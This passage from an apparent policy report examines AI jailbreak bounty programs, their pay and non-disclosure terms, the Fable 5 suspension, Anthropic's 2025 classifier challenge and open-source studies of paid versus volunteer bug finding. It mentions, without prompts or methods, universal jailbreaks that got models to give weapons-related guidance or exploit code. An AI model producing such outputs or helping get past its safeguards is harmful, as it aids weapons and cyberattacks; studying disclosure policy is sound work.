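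The company might also reply that fixes to AI models are rarely complete, so an old method can help attackers find a new one. That is a fair reason to keep the description of the method vague for longer. But an attacker would learn almost nothing useful from a statement that a universal jailbreak got past a model's biology safeguards in May and that the developer took 40 days to fix it.

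## Is it the money or the contract? Current AI programs compared

Anthropic's biology bounty requires researchers to get the company's consent before mentioning a jailbreak, even after it is fixed. The company's security bounty operates under a policy that supports publication. Both programs pay, so payment alone probably doesn't explain why researchers are freer to talk about their findings in one than in the other. Comparing programs like these is a rough way to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the contract terms.

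### The programs side by side

According to an August 2026 article by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that give outsiders a definite way to report jailbreaks. The publication rules for Anthropic's two jailbreak programs come from the same article, and most other terms in the table come from the companies' own pages. The $7,500 figure is from Quinn's coverage of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty for the news site DIGIT. The $35,000 figure is from *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a mid-2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

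| Program | Payment | Entry | Scope | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Up to $50,000 | By application | Universal jailbreaks for biology | NDA |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Up to $7,500 | Public | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's own information, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | Launch announcement gives no rule |
| Anthropic weapons-related bounty | Up to $35,000 | By application or invitation | Universal jailbreaks, mainly for biology | Only with consent, even after a fix |
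| Anthropic security bounty | Paid | Public | Infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | None | Public | Jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | After agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google AI bounty | Up to $20,000 | No entry for jailbreaks | Harmful actions by AI products, data leaks, model theft | No bounty terms for jailbreaks |
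| Meta bounty | Paid | No entry for jailbreaks | Privacy and security flaws | No bounty terms for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) bounty | Paid | No entry for jailbreaks | Security flaws | No bounty terms for jailbreaks |

OpenAI's July announcement does not spell out what the biology NDA covers, but in the preceding GPT-5.5 round it covered every finding.

Meta and xAI, like Google, already offered nothing for jailbreaks last year. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers and found that Meta's bounty paid only for privacy and security problems and that xAI had no jailbreak bounty.

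Someone who jailbreaks one of these companies' models without having signed a bounty NDA still takes a risk by speaking about it. Trying to get harmful outputs from a model breaks the developers' usage policies, and a promise not to sue security researchers may not cover people who report jailbreaks. The companies also don't have to respond to reports. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

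Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits partly explains such silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. One unanswered email could also just mean that the safety team is small or disorganized. But if the scholars are right, companies have a reason to keep findings out of the public record whether or not they pay for them.

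### Payment without silence

In the May 2026 version of its security bounty policy, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw without its written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving that permission. A reluctant company could use such a rule to delay publication for a long time. The policy also tells researchers to follow HackerOne's guidelines, which allow publication after 180 days without an answer, but a program's own policy can override those guidelines.

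Still, the terms differ greatly from those of the weapons-related bounty. Anthropic expects findings to become public and promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. Anthropic thus runs one program that pays and supports publication, one that supports publication without paying, and one that pays but forbids publication without consent. The first shows that a company can pay for findings without requiring permanent secrecy.

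OpenAI's biology bounty allows a different comparison, because its participants all sign the same contract but don't all get the same pay. In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI promised $25,000 to the first person with a true universal jailbreak, and smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion. Suppose 20 people took part and three found universal jailbreaks. One would get $25,000, two might get something, and 17 would probably get nothing, but none of the 20 could publish. Here the contract is plainly what prevents publication, since the restriction applies whether or not a participant is paid.

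Most people probably wouldn't sign the NDA without the prize, so the money does contribute to their silence. But it is the NDA that stops them from talking, and the company could change either one separately. If it kept the prize and let participants publish after a fix, all 20 could talk. Abolishing the prize but keeping the NDA would mean fewer people signed, but those who did still couldn't discuss their findings.

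Secrecy also doesn't seem to rise with the size of the prize. OpenAI doubled its top biology prize to $50,000 in July and required an NDA both before and after the increase. Its security bounty pays much more, up to $100,000 for exceptional finds, or $172,000 with bonuses, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). When that program launched in 2023, TechTarget reported that the maximum was $20,000 and that researchers could not publish what they submitted.

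In a November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) commits to crediting outsiders who report security flaws and to publishing those flaws in the CVE list, the standard public catalog of software vulnerabilities. A CVE record is usually short, and publishing one does not necessarily give the researcher permission to write a fuller account. But the public now learns that the flaw existed, in a program whose top prize has risen at least fivefold.

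### Weapons-related jailbreaks

The comparison is weaker because the programs cover different subjects. Both programs with the strictest terms deal with jailbreaks that could help someone make a weapon, while Anthropic's paid program that supports publication deals with ordinary security flaws. The danger of the subject might explain the secrecy, and payment might have no effect on it.

Anthropic has a specific reason to worry about publication in this area. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's most important threat as a universal jailbreak that is highly effective, publicly available, and used by someone for sustained help with a weapon. A researcher who posted such a jailbreak before Anthropic fixed it would create that situation.

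The reason is weaker once a jailbreak has been fixed. Anthropic expected to deal with many biology jailbreaks in one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs. More fundamental problems could take weeks to months. These periods are short compared with a ban that has no end date. They also don't clearly distinguish biology from cyberattacks, where Anthropic took a little over two weeks to fix the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension.

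0DIN, a program run by Mozilla rather than a model developer, pays for jailbreaks and eventually publishes them. While Fable 5 was suspended, 0DIN announced that 11 jailbreaks already in its collection worked on the model. It didn't say that any of them was universal, and because it sells security testing, it has every reason to publicize such a number. Still, the public got a count even though 0DIN pays its researchers for jailbreaks. But the number was embarrassing for another company, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic would be disclosing flaws in their own products.

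### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic's cyber jailbreak program has the most open terms in the table, and the company created it during a crisis. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 on June 9. The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

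On June 12 the government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related but less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic maintained that the finding was minor. When it tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic shared the report with Moussouris, the bounty critic. After reading it, she thought officials had greatly overreacted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. In its post that day, Anthropic announced that researchers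 could submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that Anthropic treats cyber and biology jailbreaks differently because of outside pressure and that the severity of the risks has little to do with it. Judging by the timing, they are largely right about why the program exists. The timing is weaker evidence about why the program allows publication, since Anthropic announced only that it would review submissions.

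Security researchers have also long published flaws, which could explain the terms just as well. In a follow-up post on its safeguards, Anthropic cited the security community's view that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. That view is about software, which defenders can patch, so it applies more easily to a jailbreak that gets a model to find bugs than to one that gets it to produce instructions for a pathogen.

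The same post contains a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, on which publication directly affects the score. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Fortune (2026) reported that outside security researchers would use it too. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
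- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score on the last of these, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. This is sensible as a measure of danger. But Anthropic plans to respond fastest to the most severe jailbreaks, so a finder who thinks the company is moving too slowly can raise her finding's severity score by posting it. The old threat of full disclosure would therefore work here too.

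The cyber program could also provide a much better test of the effect of money than anything in the table. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic has described the lack of well-paid, legitimate reporting channels as a risk, because a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak instead of reporting it. If Anthropic started paying for cyber jailbreaks without changing the publication terms, the company, model and subject would also stay the same. Any drop in the share of findings that researchers chose to publish would then be hard to attribute to the contract terms.

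### The 2025 public challenge

Anthropic has once combined payment, weapons-related questions and a lot of publicity. From February 3 to 10, 2025, it invited the public to attack a demonstration system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by new classifiers, and get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the system.

The challenge began without a prize. On its third day, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. The first entrant got through all eight on the sixth day, and four had done so by the end, one of them a team of two. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, $25,000 more than it had promised, because it also rewarded the two who had not qualified for either prize.

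Afterwards Anthropic reported that 339 people had taken part in more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. It named the winners, listed the broad types of technique that worked without publishing anyone's full prompts, and described errors in its automated grading. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* quotes Salia Asanova, one of the two winning team members, on the value of such contests, but she says nothing about her method.

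This makes it hard to argue that results must be kept secret when money and weapons-related questions are both involved. But Anthropic was testing classifiers that it did not use in its products, so a leaked jailbreak would have done less damage than one that worked on a model with millions of users. Anthropic also mostly decided what to release, and it asked participants to follow its responsible disclosure policy. The challenge is therefore better evidence that a company will publish results it paid for than that paid researchers can publish whatever they like.

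The week had two unpaid days followed by several paid ones, but Anthropic's totals for hours and chats cover the whole week, so we can't use them to compare effort before and after the prize was introduced. The late successes don't show that the prize made people try harder either, because people also had more time to learn as the week went on.

### Who can report the results

Anthropic published results from its closed testing too. Before the public challenge, it ran an invited bounty that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Of the 405 people invited, 183 took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

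A statement like that can be true and still leave out most of what an outsider would want to know. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten test questions, so readers of the headline result would not have heard of a method that worked on nine.

The number of successes in Anthropic's public challenge depended on the definition of a universal jailbreak. Four entrants got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, but Anthropic judged that only one had clearly used a universal jailbreak. It considered another borderline and decided that the other two did not meet its criteria. If the winning team had not entered, Anthropic could have announced that some 3,700 hours of attacks had produced no clearly universal jailbreak, even though three entrants had got answers to every question.

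According to Anthropic's later safeguards report, the 339 participants had all already got past the first question. Presumably others tried and failed, so the share of all entrants who succeeded was lower than four in 339. Here the missing detail made the safeguards look slightly worse than they were.

Readers can work all this out because Anthropic published enough about the challenge. Its safeguards report gives much less detail about the weapons-related bounty. The company wrote that the bounty and other testing had revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that it had effective remedies for all of them. An outsider can't tell whether "a small number" means three or 30, or how close other attempts came to working. Under the terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, a participant who thought the summary too optimistic would need Anthropic's consent to say so.

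This asymmetry matters more because the company also grades the attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise models that have withstood outside testing, so they have an incentive to understate how serious a successful attack is. They give no example of a company that has misreported bounty results, but there would be little chance of finding one when the testers can't talk.

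Governments may learn somewhat more than the public. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify US officials of significant jailbreaks and to let them test the new safeguards it builds in response. This helps with oversight, but Anthropic still judges which jailbreaks are significant.

Claims that outsiders make in public have the opposite problem, because nobody checks them first. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted examples. Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined them and said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. If the claim was false, a private report would have prevented a public false alarm. But because the researcher had posted the examples, Anthropic had to answer in public, and other people could judge the same material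 for themselves.

### What testers object to

When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were mostly critical. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they complained that the NDA silenced participants, that participants could do nothing if OpenAI rejected their submission, and that no one outside the program had a responsible way to report a jailbreak. One wrote that the bounty was very much within their area of interest, "but signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask".

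The last complaint needs qualifying for Anthropic, which lists an email address for jailbreak reports in its security bounty policy. Anthropic does not promise to pay for these reports, which fall outside the bounty. Someone who used the address would therefore be less certain of the outcome than a bounty hunter, but would not have signed the bounty's NDA.

These comments came from people who chose to post, and nobody has counted the researchers who stayed away. But Anthropic's own figures make the complaint about rejected submissions easy to understand. In its safeguards report, the company estimated that a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak, so its top reward, then $26,000, worked out at $520 an hour for somebody who succeeded. In the public challenge, the $55,000 in prizes came to about $15 an hour across all participants. Most people who attack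 a model in a contest like this will earn nothing, and if they have signed an NDA, they can't use the work to build a reputation either.

Testers have also criticized how little some programs pay. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six findings, and that its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. The post dates the program to July 2025, although OpenAI publicly announced it in March 2026. Either way, six rewards are too few to have kept many findings from the public.

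The post offers three explanations: OpenAI's systems may be robust, too few people may know about the program, or the company may be interpreting its criteria narrowly to save money. It calls the first the most likely. OpenAI also requires an attack that takes over a user's AI agent to work at least half the time to qualify. The post considers this far too strict, because an attack that rarely works can still do serious damage. It suggests that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, since outsiders can't currently tell which explanation is right.

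A company can respond to complaints about pay without responding to complaints about secrecy. OpenAI doubled its biology prize less than three months after the criticism on Hacker News, but it kept the NDA. The larger prize may attract people who thought the first one was too small for the work. It does less for the user who was interested in the problem but unwilling to sign the NDA.

If researchers who want to publish stay out, the program ends up with testers who care less about publishing. The bug hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed were mostly like this, and ranked the reward far above permission to publish. The NDA would then keep fewer findings from the public than the number of participants suggests, because many of those who signed wouldn't have written anything up anyway. OpenAI would also lose the testers with the most reason to document a finding carefully, since those are the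 ones who want to publish.

Testers who dislike one company's terms have a growing number of alternatives. In October 2026, the security company Gray Swan relaunched its contest for attacking AI models, with $300,000 in pr
ize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A company that wants the best testers may therefore have to compete on its publication terms as well as its prizes.

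## Do unpaid contributors do less when money arrives?

A program's terms decide what testers may publish, but people can also share less because of how they react to the money. Nobody has measured that reaction among people who test AI models. The closest evidence comes from open-source software, where volunteers give away their code and a few payment schemes started or stopped on a known date. In the three cases below, contributors worked largely in public before and after the change, so contractual limits on publishing are unlikely to explain any drop in contributions.

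### Paying strangers to find bugs in Python

The programming language Python depends on a small team of maintainers, who alone can change its official code, and on outsiders who report bugs and propose improvements. By the end of 2019, 9,668 outsiders had done so, 78% of them only once. The average maintainer had filed 57 reports or proposals.

In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and HackerOne launched the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid outsiders $500 to $5,000 for finding unknown security flaws in Python and several other open-source projects. Python's maintainers did not know it was coming. They kept reporting bugs but did not claim the rewards, because they judged the reports. Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026), in *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, used the program to study how unpaid experts respond when someone starts paying outsiders for the same work.

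Volunteers leave projects for many reasons, so a fall in the maintainers' reports after 2013 would by itself be weak evidence that the bounty had an effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared these maintainers with those of OpenJDK, the open-source version of Java, which the bounty did not cover. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the bounty. Their trends were similar from January 2012 until the bounty began.

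| Average per maintainer per month | Python, before | Python, after | Change | Java, before | Java, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports | 0.50 | 0.36 | −29% | 1.52 | 1.45 | −4% |
| Enhancement reports | 0.42 | 0.32 | −23% | 0.43 | 0.51 | +19% |
| Code commits | 3.75 | 2.62 | −30% | 1.18 | 1.50 | +27% |

If Python's maintainers had followed Java's 4% decline in bug reports, they would have filed about 0.48 a month. They filed 0.36, which is 26% less. The same calculation gives a shortfall of 35% for enhancement reports, which propose new features or other improvements, and 45% for commits, which are confirmed changes to the code.

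This is only a rough comparison, because the average Java maintainer filed three times as many bug reports as the average Python maintainer even before the bounty. For their main estimate, Zhou and colleagues matched 75 Python maintainers with 75 Java maintainers who had similar records before the bounty. They found that the bounty reduced the Python maintainers' bug reports by 48% and their enhancement reports by 38%. Commits also fell. The remaining reports weren't longer, valid more often or more likely to include a fix, so the maintainers weren't filing fewer reports in order to write better ones.

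The matched estimate is close to the rough one for enhancement reports but nearly twice as large for bug reports. The direction of that result is more reliable than its size, because the direction held when Zhou and colleagues compared Python's maintainers with people who maintain separate Python libraries, which the bounty did not cover either.

Once a program paid outsiders to find security flaws in Python, they filed more bug reports, almost enough to make up for the drop in maintainers' reports, and the total stayed roughly level. Outsiders proposed only slightly more enhancements, though, so the program reduced the total number of enhancement reports.

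### Why the maintainers did less

Zhou and colleagues explain the decline in two steps. Outsiders hunting for rewards found bugs that the maintainers would otherwise have found, and the remaining bugs were harder to spot. The maintainers then spent less time exploring unfamiliar parts of the code, so they learned less about it and had fewer ideas for improving it.

For the first step, Zhou and colleagues looked at Python's buildbot, which constantly and automatically tests the software on different systems. After the bounty began, fewer bug reports mentioned the buildbot. Because a bounty doesn't change how an automated tool runs, they conclude that there were fewer bugs left to find. But the buildbot only raises an error. A maintainer still has to investigate it and write the report, and one who had lost enthusiasm might do less of this. The decline also includes ordinary bugs, and it would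 be surprising if a bounty for security flaws had used those up.

The evidence for the second step is better. In months when the buildbot's errors prompted maintainers to report more bugs, they also proposed more enhancements. The bugs they reported were spread across more of Python than the bugs they fixed, which supports the idea that looking for bugs led them to new parts of the code. Of the 13 maintainers who answered a survey, 11 agreed at least somewhat that what they learned from reporting bugs helped them propose enhancements, and none disagreed. However, the group was small and consisted mostly of very active contributors.

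Zhou and colleagues reject three other explanations:

- The maintainers were not too busy dealing with outsiders' reports, because the number of reports they resolved went down.
- Outsiders' ideas did not replace theirs, because outsiders proposed too few additional enhancements.
- The maintainers had not lost interest in Python, because even those who were following new reports on its issue tracker filed fewer of their own.

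The last of these rejections is the weakest. It is evidence against maintainers having simply stopped following the project, but a person can follow a project closely and still not want to do for free what strangers are paid $5,000 to do. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure motivation directly, and their results do not rule out some motivation crowding out.

The data end in December 2019, before the bounty stopped covering Python in September 2021, so they can't show whether the maintainers' reports recovered once the payments ended. A recovery would suggest that the maintainers had mainly been short of bugs to find, since new bugs would have built up while fewer outsiders looked for them. If reports stayed low, the bounty may have damaged the maintainers' motivation.

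For AI safety, the study is most relevant to volunteers who see other people being paid. It shows that these volunteers can contribute much less even when nobody has silenced them or offered them money. The best-supported explanation is that they face competition for the same findings and then learn less, rather than crowding out or a shift of effort to paid work.

The counterparts of Python's maintainers would be independent researchers who publish attack methods, tests and defenses, and who learn how models fail by breaking them. Competition may matter less to them, because Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported many universal jailbreaks in some models. But they could lose more learning, because a bounty's NDA would keep them from reading the reports. Python's maintainers could read outsiders' bug reports, though according to the researchers who studied them, this did not replace finding the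 bugs themselves.

### Sponsoring the developers themselves

The Python study does not show how people react when they get the money themselves. GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, started a program in May 2019 that lets anyone sponsor a developer. Developers sign up and decide what sponsors get in return, such as a mention in the documentation, priority help with a problem or an hour of consulting. They don't have to deliver a particular piece of software. According to GitHub's *$100 million for open source*, the program supports more than 70,000 maintainers and organizations. If they had shared the $100 million equally, each would have received about $1,400 over the program's lifetime.

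*Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses data up to June 2022 on 14,892 GitHub users who signed up for sponsorship and 87,310 randomly chosen users who did not. The paper's descriptive tables cover fewer than half of these people. About a third of those who signed up ever found a sponsor, so the researchers could estimate the effect of being eligible for money separately from the effect of receiving it.

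| | Signed up, after the program's launch | After a first sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 54% more | 16% fewer |
| Issues | about 72% more | Fewer |
| Commits | about 50% more | No clear change |

Issues are public notes about problems in a project, and Conti and colleagues use them as a measure of work for the community. The issue and commit figures in the middle column are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

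The large increases among people who signed up are hard to interpret. Conti and colleagues did not know when each person joined, so they treated everyone as having joined at the launch. Suppose a developer started several popular projects in 2020 and signed up in 2021 because admirers had begun offering money. Conti and colleagues would attribute the 2020 projects to the program. They gave more weight to people in the two groups who had been similarly active in late 2018, but this can't correct for what happened to them later.

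The drop after a first sponsorship is more relevant here, and the comparison is better, because the developers who weren't sponsored had also signed up and were still waiting. Sponsored developers started more new projects in the month the money arrived and fewer in later months. Conti and colleagues interpret the drop as crowding out, and suggest that the money may have made developers see their contributions as a market exchange instead of a service to the community.

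Diverted effort would explain the results at least as well. The developers' commits held steady, but they started fewer things and opened fewer issues. We would expect this from someone who has promised sponsors priority support and now spends evenings on the sponsored project, while enjoying programming as much as ever. Comparing developers who made such promises with those who made none would help separate the two explanations.

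The payments might also have been so small that they discouraged people, as in the experiments by Gneezy and Rustichini. Conti and colleagues tested this using GitHub's offer to match up to $5,000 of a developer's sponsorship income during the first year. They found no further drop in new projects when the matching money ended. But GitHub stopped accepting applications for matching on January 1, 2020, and the study includes people who found their first sponsor long after that. Many of them probably had no matching money to lose, which weakens the test.

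Even sponsored developers may have shared more than they would have without the program. An increase of 54% followed by a drop of 16% leaves new projects about 29% above their starting level (1.54 × 0.84 = 1.29). This calculation combines estimates from two different comparisons and assumes the doubtful 54% is correct, but Conti and colleagues also think the program's overall effect was positive.

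The study covers only public activity on GitHub, so a developer who moved new work into private projects would look the same as one who had stopped. In the notation of the earlier test, the study measures *n* × *p*, the number of contributions that reach the public. That is the quantity of interest, but the study can't show whether *n* or *p* changed.

### Unpaid help on another site

Medappa, Tunc and Li (2023), in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, studied the same GitHub program and also tracked developers' activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions for free. These developers had listed themselves for sponsorship but had not necessarily received any money.

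After listing themselves, these developers did more maintenance on GitHub, such as reviewing other people's proposed code changes. They proposed about as many changes of their own as before. On Stack Overflow, they asked and answered fewer questions but edited and reviewed other people's posts as much as before.

Medappa and colleagues suggest that the prospect of money makes a difference to maintenance because the work is dull, while people write new code because they like it. However, proposals for new code fell among the developers most involved in the open-source community, which the researchers attribute to crowding out. This resembles the Senegal donation experiment, in which the most generous people cut back most.

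The two GitHub studies had different results for creative work. Conti and colleagues counted new projects and found a large increase among people who signed up, while Medappa and colleagues counted proposed changes to existing code and found no increase. Part of the large increase may also have come from developers who were already on the rise choosing to sign up.

The Stack Overflow result is the best evidence in this group that payment diverts effort. Developers did more on GitHub, where they could earn money, and shared less knowledge on Stack Overflow, where they could not. A study of GitHub alone would have missed the loss. AI bounties could cause a similar loss that would not show up in counts of reports or papers. A tester might report more jailbreaks to companies and publish as many formal papers as before, but stop writing the forum posts that teach newcomers how to test a model.

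The result may not apply well to programmers today, since they have largely stopped using Stack Overflow. According to *Can Open Source Survive AI?* (2026), users asked fewer than 3,100 questions there in December 2025, compared with more than 3,700 in the site's first month in 2008, because many now ask a chatbot. Sponsorship also supports a person regardless of what they work on, so both studies apply better to grants for independent safety researchers than to a prize for one universal jailbreak.

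### Curl after the bounty

Curl is the opposite case, because its bounty ended. By then, the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has published figures on what happened afterwards.

| 2026 | Bounty | Where people sent reports | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yes, until the end of the month | HackerOne | Flood of worthless reports |
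| February | No | GitHub | Far fewer reports |
| March and April | No | HackerOne | About twice as many reports as in 2025; 15% to 16% confirmed |
| July | No | Closed | The maintainers took the month off from reports |
| October | No | HackerOne; from October 26, GitHub for less serious flaws | Fixes for 22 vulnerabilities in one release |
| November | No | As in late October | 81 vulnerabilities confirmed so far in the year |

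The February drop in reports to curl probably had more to do with its move from HackerOne to GitHub that month, or with people needing time to find the new address, than with the loss of the bounty. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wondered whether the move explained part of the drop. He returned to HackerOne on March 1 without restoring the bounty, and the reports came back.

Real findings increased more than reports did. Fewer than five of every 100 reports that curl received in 2025 were real. In spring 2026, with double the volume and a confirmed share of 15.5%, the time it took to receive 100 reports in 2025 would bring about 31 real ones, at least six times as many. The pace continued into late May, when Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, expected curl to have published 30 vulnerabilities before the year was half over and described the security team's load as the heaviest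 it had ever had.

Better AI tools could explain both the number of reports and the higher share of real ones. In April, Stenberg asked other open-source developers whether they were seeing the same thing, and people from more than 20 projects, including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel, said yes. This informal poll is a rough version of the Java comparison, because those projects saw a similar rise and are very unlikely to have all stopped paying in the same month.

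Removing the bounty may still have helped reduce the number of worthless reports. They didn't return when curl went back to HackerOne, where people looking for easy money would have known to find the project. Better AI models are another possible explanation here too, since a careless person using a good model may report a real bug by accident.

The word "unpaid" also needs some care here. According to Stenberg, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that a scanning service run by Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November, of which curl confirmed five. The same service had found curl's most serious flaw of the year in September. Curl paid nothing for any of this, but the people who build such tools presumably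 draw salaries, and their employers get to show what the tools can do. Joanna Rutkowska's old objection to the "No More Free Bugs" campaign, that nobody really works for free, fits these companies well.

The curl case also doesn't test Deci's claim that people lose interest once payments end. That would require following the same people before and after payments ended, and most people who report a flaw to curl have never reported one there before. Many former bounty hunters may have left unnoticed because so many newcomers arrived with AI tools.

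Curl does show that a project could get many real findings in 2026 without offering a reward. A bounty might have brought in more, but curl had no use for more because it was short of people to read the reports. Its maintainers were already so overwhelmed that they refused all vulnerability reports in July, except those from customers with support contracts.

Payment also made no difference to whether the public heard about a finding. Curl's policy is to publish every report once it has dealt with it, including the wrong ones. On October 26 it began asking people to post flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. Over the previous few years, more than 90% of submissions had fallen below the "high" level. Stenberg accepts that posting flaws publicly gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them before a fixed version comes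 out, but he saw no other way to cope. Curl became more open after it stopped paying, but it did so because of the number of reports it was receiving.

An AI company that dropped its bounty shouldn't expect the same result as curl, which removed only one of several rewards. People who report a flaw to curl can still be named in a public advisory, and they can study the source code without asking anyone. Somebody who jailbreaks a commercial model breaks the company's usage policy and, at most companies, gets neither money nor public credit for reporting it. If a company keeps its reports private, the bounty may be nearly the only reward it offers.

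### Jailbreakers who still publish

Some people still publish jailbreaks without being paid. A researcher known as Pliny, whose claims about Fable 5 Anthropic disputed in June 2026, posted his examples publicly while OpenAI was running its private biology bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that many jailbreakers choose to post on X, which suggests he is not unusual.

This rules out only the most extreme crowding-out view, that bounties end free sharing. It doesn't show how many people have stopped. Someone who used to post jailbreaks and now sells them under an NDA leaves no public trace, and neither does someone who lost interest. Well-known jailbreakers are also probably more likely than beginners to keep publishing, since an audience matters more to them.

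Pliny's case also shows that just counting public posts would be misleading. If Anthropic was right about his examples, his post added less to public knowledge than it seemed to. Curl's maintainers check each report and publish the verdict, so an outsider can tell that 15% were real. Nobody checks jailbreaks posted on social media this way.

The method of the Python study could work here. OpenAI doubled its biology prize in July 2026, while Google continued to pay nothing for jailbreaks. A researcher could collect public jailbreak reports for both companies' models from before and after July, test which ones work, and see whether the number of working jailbreaks fell for OpenAI relative to Google. One main difficulty is that both companies keep releasing new models with different safeguards, which changes how many jailbreaks there are to find. The other is that people who wanted to publish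 might move from OpenAI's models to Google's, which would raise Google's number and make the public's loss look larger than it was.

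## Can evaluators under contract publish what they find?

A developer has more control over an organization that tests a model before release than over a bounty hunter. An evaluator who refuses the developer's terms can't test the unreleased model, while a bounty hunter who refuses an NDA can still test the public version and publish. The developer may also pay the evaluator, review the text before publication and decide, even if no contract mentions it, whether to invite the evaluator back for the next model.

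### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI published parts of its agreements with outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Every evaluator signs an NDA. Evaluators may use their results for research and academic publication, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. They may not reveal OpenAI's confidential information, which includes the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date.

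Releasing a model therefore removes one obstacle to publishing results about it. But the clause also covers unreleased versions, and evaluators often test an early version that is never released. Under another excerpt, which seems to come from a different kind of agreement, most confidentiality duties end after two years. METR, one of OpenAI's evaluators, tested GPT-5 in August 2025 and published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, so a finding withheld for two years would usually describe an old model.

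OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The approval clause it quotes doesn't limit it to those two grounds.

OpenAI offers all its evaluators compensation, in money or free use of its models, and says that this never depends on the results. Some evaluators decline the compensation but still sign the NDA, so declining doesn't free them to publish.

### METR's terms when nobody pays it

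METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from them, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

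METR has substantial independent funding, but it still limits what its staff can say. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, animal codenames such as "playful-panda" for unreleased models, and mock interrogations for new staff. Employees may not use non-public information to comment on AI companies. METR also asks them to avoid general remarks, such as saying that no company is close to being able to do some task, because a listener might work out what METR had seen. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model counts as a slip.

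METR's agreements have changed a good deal over the years, while the companies' payments to it have stayed at zero.

| METR's work | What the company controlled |
|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | Everything, under an NDA |
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review and approval of the published report |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Release of its own non-public information, but not approval of the text |
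| Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | Scope by agreement, and redactions |

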